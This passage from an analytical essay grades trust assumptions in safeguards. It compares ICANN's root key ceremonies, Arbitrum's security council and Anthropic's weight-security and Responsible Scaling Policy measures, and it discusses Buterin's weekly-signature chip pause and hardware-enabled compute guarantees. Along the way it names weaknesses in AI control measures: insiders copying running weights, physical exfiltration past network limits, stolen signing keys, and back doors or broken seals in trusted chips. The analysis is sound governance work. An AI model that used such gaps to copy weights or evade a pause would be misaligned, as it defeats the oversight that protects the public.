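For that ceremony, the quorum consisted of one organisation's employees instead of independent outsiders, much as Sky Mavis had permission to sign for another Ronin validator. ICANN announced the change and streamed the ceremony, so outsiders could have detected misuse in the room but could not have blocked it by staying away. ICANN also produced nine months of signatures at once, so the officers could not withhold approval for the rest of the year.

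The policy now covers signatures stockpiled for later use. Making them requires the consent of both ICANN's affiliate and Verisign, with approval from their executives, and no signature may last more than 21 days. In-person ceremonies did not resume until 2022, according to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026).

Replacing the key takes far longer than signing with it. Computers store the public half of the root key, and any that lack the new one when ICANN switches to it can no longer look up names. ICANN postponed the first replacement from 2017 to 2018 because some computers did not seem to have the new key. It abandoned a key generated in 2023 because the manufacturer was ending support for the devices that held it. The current replacement began in 2024, and the switch came on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that the switch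 went to plan, with some systems affected, and that ICANN will revoke the old key in January 2027.

### Weights in storage and in use

The root key can produce a short signature without leaving its device. Model weights are different because the developer must use the whole file, all day, on many machines.

Suppose a developer encrypts a model's weights and splits the key among nine trustees, any five of whom can rebuild it. A thief who steals the disk cannot read the weights without five trustees' shares, so the stored weights are safe if at least five trustees are honest. To answer a customer's question, though, the developer has to load the decrypted weights into its chips' memory. The operator who administers those machines can then copy the weights without the trustees knowing. For weights in use, the grade is therefore 1 of 1, with the operator as the one trusted party. The trustees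 also cannot reliably withdraw access later, because the operator may have kept a copy.

Splitting the key still protects backups, and models that a developer has finished but decided not to run. It also means that keyholders must jointly decide to run a model for the first time.

A two-person rule can cover model weights in use as well as in storage. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, published in May 2025 when the company released Claude Opus 4, described more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to model weights. ASL-3 was the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, sets of precautions that become stricter as models become more capable.

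If any two authorised employees can approve access, the rule is 2 of N, and all but one of them must be honest. If each of 20 authorised employees has an independent 1 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 18 percent, and the chance that at least two are is 1.7 percent. With 200 employees, the chance of at least two rises to 60 percent. These figures overstate the danger, since two corrupt employees would have to find each other, and approaching an honest colleague would risk exposure, but they are still a reason to keep the list short.

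Someone who can change the authorisation software may not need a second person's approval. Anthropic says it also tightened its procedures for approving changes and restricted which programs can run on its employees' computers.

Anthropic also limits how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights, and blocks suspicious traffic. Because the weights are large, a low limit makes copying them slow. If they take up a terabyte, copying them takes about 28 hours at ten megabytes a second and more than 11 days at one megabyte a second. Text answers to customers are tiny by comparison, so a low limit barely affects them. Anthropic described these limits as preliminary and expected them to eventually make theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken into its systems. Network limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage drive.

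Anthropic aimed these measures mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the levels, at the time required protection against attackers including criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" from the standard. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, quotes this passage while arguing that the company falls short of the policy.

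Part of the dispute concerns people at partner companies who can reach the machines but don't have permission to access the weights. Developers often rent computers from cloud companies, so an insider at either firm might copy the weights, and both firms have to be honest to prevent it. Anthropic's defenders believe its protections cover such people, but outsiders cannot check.

In 2024, the research institute RAND published a five-level scale for the security of model weights. The first level is meant to stop amateurs, and the fifth to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. A standard that leaves out state-compromised insiders belongs around the middle of the scale at best. Any grade for weights should therefore specify the attacker. A two-person rule might score well against a lone disgruntled engineer but very poorly against an intelligence agency that can recruit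 several employees.

Joint computation would let several parties run a model without anybody holding the usable weights. Suppose the model has to multiply a weight of 7, split into the same pieces as before, by a customer's input of 4. As in the toy signature, the holders can each multiply their own pieces by 4 and then combine the results. The result is 6 instead of 28 only because the example uses the prime 11, and a real system would use a prime large enough to avoid this.

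Some steps in a neural network, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, require the holders to exchange messages, because a holder cannot tell from one piece whether the hidden number is negative. They have to do this repeatedly for each word the model writes. This is far too slow for large models, so for now a rule that continues to apply while a model runs has to rely on hardware.

### Three weekly signatures for AI chips

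Shared control over chips avoids the copying problem. A thief can duplicate weights at no cost, but has to buy or steal every chip.

Buterin proposed a form of it in *d/acc* (2025), an essay on building defensive technology without concentrating power. He preferred to regulate AI through legal liability. If he became convinced that something stronger was needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

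Makers of industrial AI hardware would add a trusted chip that lets the hardware keep running only if it receives three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of which must have no military affiliation. The signatures would be the same for every device, so the bodies could not authorise one data centre without authorising all of them. Buterin adds that the chips could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain.

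All three bodies must sign to keep the chips running, so any one of them can halt computing worldwide. The scheme is 1 of 3 as a safeguard against a runaway AI, because one honest body that sees the danger can stop the chips by not signing. It is 3 of 3 as a way to keep computing available, the N-of-N grade that Buterin ranks below a single trusted party.

Suppose each body fails to sign on time in one week out of a thousand, because of a technical fault, a strike or a cyberattack. Over a year, there would be 156 chances for an accidental halt.

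| Signatures needed to keep running | Honest bodies needed for a justified pause | Chance of an accidental halt in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 | practically zero |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.016% |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 14.5% |

A 3-of-3 rule makes sense only if failing to pause would be much worse than stopping by mistake. Buterin says that the ability to pause would do developers little harm until someone used it, but a one-in-seven yearly chance of an accidental halt would do considerable harm. Letting the bodies sign a month ahead would prevent most accidents. It would also let a dangerous system run for up to an extra month, just as ICANN's nine-month stockpile kept signatures available whether or not the officers still agreed.

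Buterin also expects a limit on hardware to outlast rules tied to today's training methods, because computing power has mattered across several generations of AI. Inspectors could check random samples. The nuisance of going online every week would discourage governments from extending the scheme to laptops, and building the rule into hardware would make it hard to exempt armies, which he thinks are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. He thinks that if anyone must be limited, everyone should be. He contrasts this with the strategy of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to win a decisive lead and then press China to accept limits.

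The all-or-nothing design that prevents favouritism also makes refusing to sign extremely disruptive. To stop one company that it suspects of training a dangerous model, a body must also halt hospitals, banks and every rival developer, so it may wait for stronger evidence than it would need to close one data centre. A body could also threaten a halt to get its way in an unrelated dispute. Separate signatures for each data centre would remove both problems but allow the exemptions that Buterin wanted to rule out.

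The 1-of-3 grade also requires the honest body to keep its signing key safe. If two bodies sign and the third refuses, a government that wants its chips to keep running only has to steal the third body's key. Each body would need an arrangement at least as careful as ICANN's, with its key split among people who work for different employers.

Chips made before the scheme began limit what a refusal can achieve. If the world's computing power doubles every year and all new chips carry the device, those older chips still supply 12.5 percent of the total after three years. Even if everybody cooperated from the first day, more than three years would have to pass before a pause could reach the lower end of Buterin's 90 to 99 percent.

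All of this depends on the company that makes the trusted chip. If the maker leaves a back door, or can change the chip's instructions remotely, it can keep selected chips running without the signatures or stop them even when the signatures are given. One manufacturer can then override three international bodies, so the grade is close to 1 of 1 for both kinds of failure. Owners also keep the chips in their own buildings for years, which gives a determined state plenty of time to defeat the seal.

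Buterin concedes that the pause button has "holes" and calls it a stopgap. He expects that in five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today.

### Hardware that can prove what it did

A series of papers from June 2025 proposes a more general device that could both stop a chip and prove how it was used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which encrypts the chip's data and signs statements about its work. One enclosure could also hold several chips. An attempt to open the enclosure would erase the secrets inside, including the signing key, and could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

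The designers kept this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Otherwise, a hacker who found one flaw might destroy thousands of chips at once. The separation removes that common cause of failure, but it also weakens remote enforcement against cheats.

The processor could also enforce rules on what the chip does. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that it accept changes to those rules only when the appropriate stakeholders approve. This is a k-of-N approval rule, but its default outcome can differ from Buterin's. In his scheme, the chips stop if the signatories stop signing, whereas chips with a guarantee processor can keep working under the old rules if stakeholders stop approving changes. Absent stakeholders would then block improvements, including urgent repairs.

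With such a device, a developer could encrypt a model so that only a sealed enclosure can decrypt it, and trustees could decide which enclosures receive the key. The operator would see only questions and answers. The trustees' 5-of-9 rule would then protect running weights as well as stored ones, provided that the device's maker was honest and the seal did not fail.

How strong the seal must be depends on its purpose. The second paper argues that for checking compliance with an agreement, it is enough that tampering leaves traces, because nobody could tamper with many devices without being found out. Suppose a state has 100,000 enclosures and opens 1,000 of them. Inspecting 300 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was opened. If the state opens only ten, the chance falls to 3 percent, but ten chips are too few to train a frontier model.

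Evidence of tampering is less useful for protecting weights. Opening one enclosure may be enough to copy them, and an inspector who finds the broken seal a month later cannot get them back. Enforcing a pause falls between the two cases, because a state that has secretly prepared its chips can ignore the pause until inspectors arrive.

Both papers describe designs, and the seal has not yet been tested against a state that owns the chips and wants to open them. The plan is to open-source the technology, which would let rivals look for flaws in the design but not confirm that a factory had built the device to match.

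### Agreements between rival states

Another paper in the series, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), covers the use of such devices between countries, where the two sides cannot simply choose a manufacturer to trust. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, defines the task as showing one actor that another is following agreed rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

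Ordinary inspections do not work well for computing, because an inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is calculating without special tools, while one with full access to the code and data would learn too much. The Initiative summarises a longer report that examined five families of possible agreements. Some resemble older agreements on sensitive information and dual-use goods, and are about as easy to verify. Others require evidence about the content of computations, which is new.

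The Initiative thinks limited verification of low-sensitivity computations is already possible with confidential computing, a feature of Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips that shields data while the chip processes it. For the most sensitive computations, it calls for heavy investment in secure data centres and estimates that a scalable system could take a few years of intense effort. The Initiative is cautiously optimistic but doubts that industry alone would meet the standard states expect in arms control.

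Nvidia can act as a fairly neutral third party between two American companies that use its chips. A Chinese government relying on the same chip feature would have to assume that Nvidia, an American company, had left no back door for American intelligence. A 1-of-1 assumption about a rival country's manufacturer is close to the worst grade a state could accept.

Devices that both sides build can improve the grade. Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. Britain and Norway jointly designed an instrument to check whether a sealed container held weapons-grade plutonium without revealing anything else about the contents. For AI, each state could build its own checking computer, and both computers could rerun a random sample of a data centre's work inside a sealed room. The arrangement has a different grade for each harm:

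- **A breach goes unnoticed.** Both computers must fail, so the inspecting state has to rely only on its own. This is 1 of 2.
- **Secrets leak.** Either computer could smuggle out data, so both must be honest, which is 2 of 2. The host can limit the damage by controlling the only cable out of the room and allowing one yes-or-no answer a week, or 52 bits a year. A terabyte of weights contains 8 trillion.
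- **A false accusation.** Either computer could report a breach that did not happen. If the two disagree, no neutral program can settle the question, and the states are back to diplomacy.

Each side would also want to examine the other's computer, but a host cannot let an inspector take away a machine that has handled secrets. The builder could instead supply ten identical machines. The other side would pick one at random to use and dismantle the rest. A builder who rigs one machine has a one in ten chance of it being chosen, and a builder who rigs all ten is certain to be caught, as long as the examination can recognise the rigging.

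Both computers may still contain chips from the same factory or use the same software to rerun the work. A flaw in the shared chips or software could make both miss the same breach, so two separately built machines would give little more protection than one. A state that wants the 1-of-2 grade needs parts that its rival did not supply and that the two machines do not share. It may have to use older chips that it can make at home and check smaller samples.

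## Grading several safeguards together

An AI developer may have to pass an audit, obtain a licence and persuade a group of key-holders before it can release a model. Each safeguard has its own grade, but the grade of the whole arrangement also depends on how the safeguards are combined and who can remove one.

### When all must fail and when one is enough

In some arrangements, harm happens only if every safeguard fails. For example, a dangerous model might reach the public only if the auditor misses the fault, the licensing body approves the model and the key-holders release the key. In other arrangements, one failure is enough, as when three guards watch three different doors and a thief can try them all.

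Suppose the auditor misses a dangerous fault 25 percent of the time, the licensing body wrongly approves a dangerous model 10 percent of the time, and the key-holders wrongly approve one 1 percent of the time. If these failures are independent and all three must happen for the harm to occur, its probability is 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.01, or 0.025 percent. If any one failure is enough, the probability is 1 − 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.99, or about 33 percent.

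The 0.025 percent figure depends on the licensing body and the key-holders doing their own checks. If the licensing body approves whatever passes the audit, and the key-holders release whatever has a licence, every fault the auditor misses gets through. The figure is then 25 percent, a thousand times higher, even if everyone in both groups is honest and follows the procedure.

Real arrangements usually fall in between. Suppose the auditor misses 25 out of 100 dangerous faults, 20 because the developer left out the evidence and 5 through carelessness. A licensing body and key-holders who work from the same documents will miss all 20, though they will probably catch the other 5. About 20 percent of the faults then get through. An auditor who was never careless would hardly change that, but complete disclosure by the developer would cut it to less than 0.01 percent.

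A grader therefore needs to know how often the licensing body approves dangerous models that have already passed an audit. The body's error rate across all dangerous models probably understates this, because a fault that an auditor missed is likely to be harder to spot than most.

Like joint licensing, this arrangement blocks some safe models. If the auditor wrongly objects to 5 percent of them, the licensing body refuses 10 percent, and the key-holders fail to assemble 2 percent of the time, the arrangement blocks about 16 percent.

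Designers can sometimes change which failures are enough to cause harm. Scroll, a rollup, lets a small group pause the whole chain in an emergency. If lifting the pause required a majority of its security council, a minority could keep users' money frozen by refusing to vote. Scroll therefore let a minority of the council lift it, and L2BEAT concludes that a permanent freeze now requires a majority of the council to refuse to lift the pause. A pause that expired automatically would be another solution.

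### Making the same assumption twice

Ed Felten, a co-founder of the company that built Arbitrum, wrote about trust-efficient design in a post on Arbitrum's forum in November 2022. He treats a trust assumption as a drawback that can be worth accepting if it brings enough benefit and the designers are open about it. A design becomes more efficient if it gives the same benefits with fewer assumptions, or more benefits with the same ones. Felten offers two principles for making designs more efficient.

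A system can reduce its risk of failure by making the same trust assumption twice instead of making two separate ones. Felten's example is a rollup that needs somebody to store its data and somebody to check its results. If two groups do these jobs, each has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, and either failure is fatal, the rollup fails 1.99 percent of the time. If one group does both jobs, the failure rate can be as low as 1 percent.

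Felten limits this to cases where a failure of either component is as harmful as a failure of both, so it doesn't contradict the case for independent safeguards. If the second group is a backup, harm happens only when both fail. Two separate groups then allow harm 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for a single group acting as its own backup.

Separating the key-holders from the licensing body could raise or lower the risk. If the key-holders only carry out the licensing body's decisions, a dangerous model gets out when the licensing body errs or when the key-holders release the key without permission. With the error rates above, that happens 10.9 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if the licensing body held the key itself. If the key-holders judge each model for themselves, keeping the two groups separate cuts the rate to 0.1 percent.

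The saving also depends on the group being equally good at both jobs. A committee that stores data reliably may not have the computers to check results, and "honest" in Felten's sense includes being competent. Trusting that committee with both jobs then means making two assumptions about the same people. Giving one group both powers also gives attackers more reason to bribe it.

The other principle is that a designer who already relies on an assumption should look for other ways to benefit from it, as when a rollup lets its data committee confirm results immediately. An AI company could apply this to embedded evaluators. Anthropic already relies on METR's staff not to leak the confidential material they see, so it could show them more without trusting another organisation. This adds no risk only if leaking the new material would do no more damage than leaking the old. Some training logs might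 qualify, but model weights would not.

### Who can change the rules

Someone who can change the rules can remove a safeguard without defeating it, so a grader should treat the power to change the rules as another way to cause the harm.

Token holders vote on ordinary upgrades to the rollup Arbitrum One. An approved upgrade waits 8 days on the rollup, 6 days and 8 hours while the message passes to Ethereum, and another 3 days there. L2BEAT puts the total at 17 days and 8 hours. A user who objects needs 6 days and 8 hours to withdraw coins, plus up to a day to force the withdrawal if the operator will not cooperate. That leaves 10 days to decide, the same exit window L2BEAT gives for a rollup with these delays.

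A 2024 proposal on the voting site Goverland gave two reasons for lengthening Arbitrum's delay. Users would have more time to leave, and the security council would have more time to act if token holders passed a malicious upgrade. The delay does not bind the council, because any nine of its twelve members, acting together, can change the code immediately.

Many projects have no such delay. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025), as cited by IPTF, a privacy group at the Ethereum Foundation, found that 86 percent of 129 layer 2 projects allowed instant upgrades, which left users no time to leave. For a Stage 1 rating, L2BEAT requires a delay of at least seven days if anyone outside the security council starts the upgrade. A delay also does little to protect users who cannot move their coins while it runs. If a small group could pause withdrawals for a week, a 10-day window would leave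 users only three days to withdraw.

A flaw in Arbitrum's upgrade system would have let anyone remove a contract's permission to carry out token holders' most important decisions. They would have lost that ability until the council restored it. According to *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), an attacker's message would have had to wait seven days before taking effect, which gave the council time to intervene. The council fixed the flaw using its power to act instantly, but that power would endanger users if nine members turned corrupt.

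#### A policy its owner can rewrite

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no such delay. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with narrower commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all such competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse.

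Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

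The revision did not change the pledge's grade, because the pledge always depended on Anthropic's willingness to keep it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, and the company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. The policy gives outsiders no veto and no right to advance notice, so every promise in it has a grade of 1 of 1 for them.

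The revision made Anthropic's reasoning easier to check. The company now has to publish risk reports every three to six months. If a report justifies going ahead largely because competitors pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must both approve it.

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by 8 July, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In April it gave the Trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. Until July it promised the fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, because it considers some of the material too sensitive to share more widely. Two hundred readers may be enough to include an honest insider, unless the company picks them for their discretion.

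Advance notice lets a rollup's users withdraw their coins before a change takes effect, but people whom a dangerous AI model might harm have no similar way to protect themselves. Notice would still help if a regulator, a large customer or an insurer could act in time. A company's promise to give 60 days' notice of any change would bind it only if dropping the promise also took 60 days and an outsider could enforce this through a contract or a law.

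### Two grade cards

A grade card lists what a single M of N figure leaves out. The table gives one for Arbitrum One and one for a hypothetical AI developer. The developer hires one auditor, who sees only what the developer supplies, and it needs a licence for each public release. Nine trustees hold a key to the stored weights, and five of them must agree before a release. The developer also has a working copy of the weights because it has to run the model to test it.

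| | Arbitrum One | Hypothetical AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Someone steals users' coins | A dangerous model reaches the public |
| Parties | The operator, any number of watchers, 12 council members, token holders, Ethereum's validators | The developer, one auditor, one licensing body, nine trustees |
| Rule | A result stands unless a watcher disproves it; nine council members can change the code | The auditor reports, the licensing body approves and five trustees release the key |
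| Safety assumption | One honest watcher, four honest council members, an honest majority of Ethereum's validators and sound code, all at once | The developer discloses everything and nobody leaks the working copy; in addition, the auditor, the licensing body or five trustees do their job |
| Liveness assumption | To withdraw: Ethereum accepts the transaction. To make an urgent repair: nine willing council members | The auditor, the licensing body and five trustees are all willing to proceed |
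| Effective N | Watchers: unknown. Council: at most 12, and perhaps one if all rely on the same engineers | One for hidden evidence, because everyone works from the developer's documents; up to three for evidence it discloses |
| Motives | Large holders protect their own money; council members protect their reputations | The developer profits from release; the auditor wants to be hired again; the licensing body fears blame |
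| Consequence of failure | Theft is usually permanent; a blocked withdrawal may be temporary | Permanent if the weights get out; limited if the developer can switch the model off |
| Who can change the rules | Nine council members, at once; token holders, after 17 days and 8 hours | The legislature, for the licence; the board, on the same day, for the developer's own testing policy |

Arbitrum One's liveness is strong. L2BEAT's *Arbitrum One* reports that users can leave despite a malicious operator, even if the council disappears.

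The entry on the council's effective N is less reassuring. In October 2025 the council approved a change to one setting to fix a fault that could have made computers running the rollup disagree about its state. Arbitrum contributors prepared the transaction for members to sign, according to *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025). Members who could not check it were relying on those contributors. Council member Bartek Kiepuszewski comes from L2BEAT, which rates the rollup. He is probably better able than most to check an upgrade, but readers of the rating should know about his seat.

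On the developer's card, the trustees matter less than their 5-of-9 rule suggests, because an insider can copy the working weights without asking them. If this happens 2 percent of the time, a dangerous model gets out 2.02 percent of the time even if the three safeguards fail independently. That is about 81 times the 0.025 percent above. Halving the auditor's error rate would lower the total by about 0.01 percentage points, while halving the chance of a leak would lower it by a full point.

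The card would look worse for a different harm. If the developer uses a dangerous model only inside the company, it needs no licence and no key, so the developer is the only safeguard.

### Can a system do without trust?

In November 2025, Buterin and colleagues at the Ethereum Foundation published the Trustless Manifesto. They argue that Ethereum's success has made it fragile because users rely on a shrinking set of intermediaries, such as the operators who put rollup transactions in order. According to Blockworks, a crypto news outlet, they call trustless design "the only defense" and set out three laws: no critical secrets, no indispensable intermediaries and no unverifiable outcomes.

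Each law rules out a kind of 1-of-1 grade. If a system depends on one party's secret, that party can betray everyone. If it depends on one intermediary, that intermediary can stop it. If nobody can verify an outcome, users have to believe whoever reports it. Arbitrum One does well on intermediaries and verification, but the council's keys are critical secrets on any strict reading, since any nine of them can rewrite the code.

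The hypothetical developer breaks the first two laws on purpose, because its weights are a critical secret that the safeguards exist to protect, and a licensing body would be useless if developers could bypass it. The laws suit systems in which users look after their own money, but restraining a company on the public's behalf requires someone who can refuse permission. The law against unverifiable outcomes carries over best, because the public gains whenever it can check a developer's claims.

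Scholars have long objected to the word "trustless". The published version of *Trust in blockchain-based systems* (Becker and Bodó) contrasts writers who call blockchains "trust-free" with others who think that trust moves to miners, software developers and new intermediaries such as exchanges. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a report for the US standards agency NIST, points out that users need sound cryptography as well as bug-free code and an honest majority. Anyone who does not run a full copy of the software also relies on others to process their transactions fairly.

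Yaga and colleagues also describe a 2013 episode that shows who could change Bitcoin's rules in practice. A flaw in a new version of the most popular Bitcoin software split the blockchain into two competing chains. The developers had to pick one, knowing that some users' transactions on the other would become invalid, and they went back to the old version. Although Bitcoin had no security council, a few people made the decision and the network followed.

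De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2020), in *Blockchain as a confidence machine*, instead distinguish trust from confidence. In their sense, trusting somebody means knowingly accepting a risk, while having confidence in a system means expecting it to work as usual. They argue that blockchains use mathematics and incentives to raise confidence in the record, but that this confidence still depends on the people who run and govern the network.

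The card for Arbitrum One supports the view that trust moves, because users rely less on the operator and more on watchers, council members and programmers. But trust can also shrink when it moves. An operator with full control could steal the coins alone, whereas a thief on Arbitrum One could succeed only if every watcher failed, nine council members were corrupt, a majority of Ethereum's validators were corrupt, or the code had a flaw. The distinction between trust and confidence matters in practice for 1-of-N systems, because confident users may stop watching.

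### Replacing the card with one letter

If a rating agency reduced each card to a single grade, the rollup and the developer could both get "1 of N" for safety, because any watcher can disprove a false rollup result and any of three safeguards can stop the developer's release. Readers would not learn that nine people can override the watchers, or that the developer can mislead all three safeguards by leaving out a document.

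Averaging safeguards' scores ignores how the safeguards work together. Suppose an agency scores three safeguards 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, for an average of 6.3. If the three are backups for one another, 6.3 is too low, because either strong safeguard can stop the harm on its own. If each guards a separate door, 6.3 is far too high, because a thief will use the door with a score of 1.

A letter grade for a whole system can also hide a part that it shares with other systems. Five rollups could all have good grades but run the same proof system, so one bug would put the users of all five at risk. This is another reason to publish the proof-system ratings that Buterin wants.
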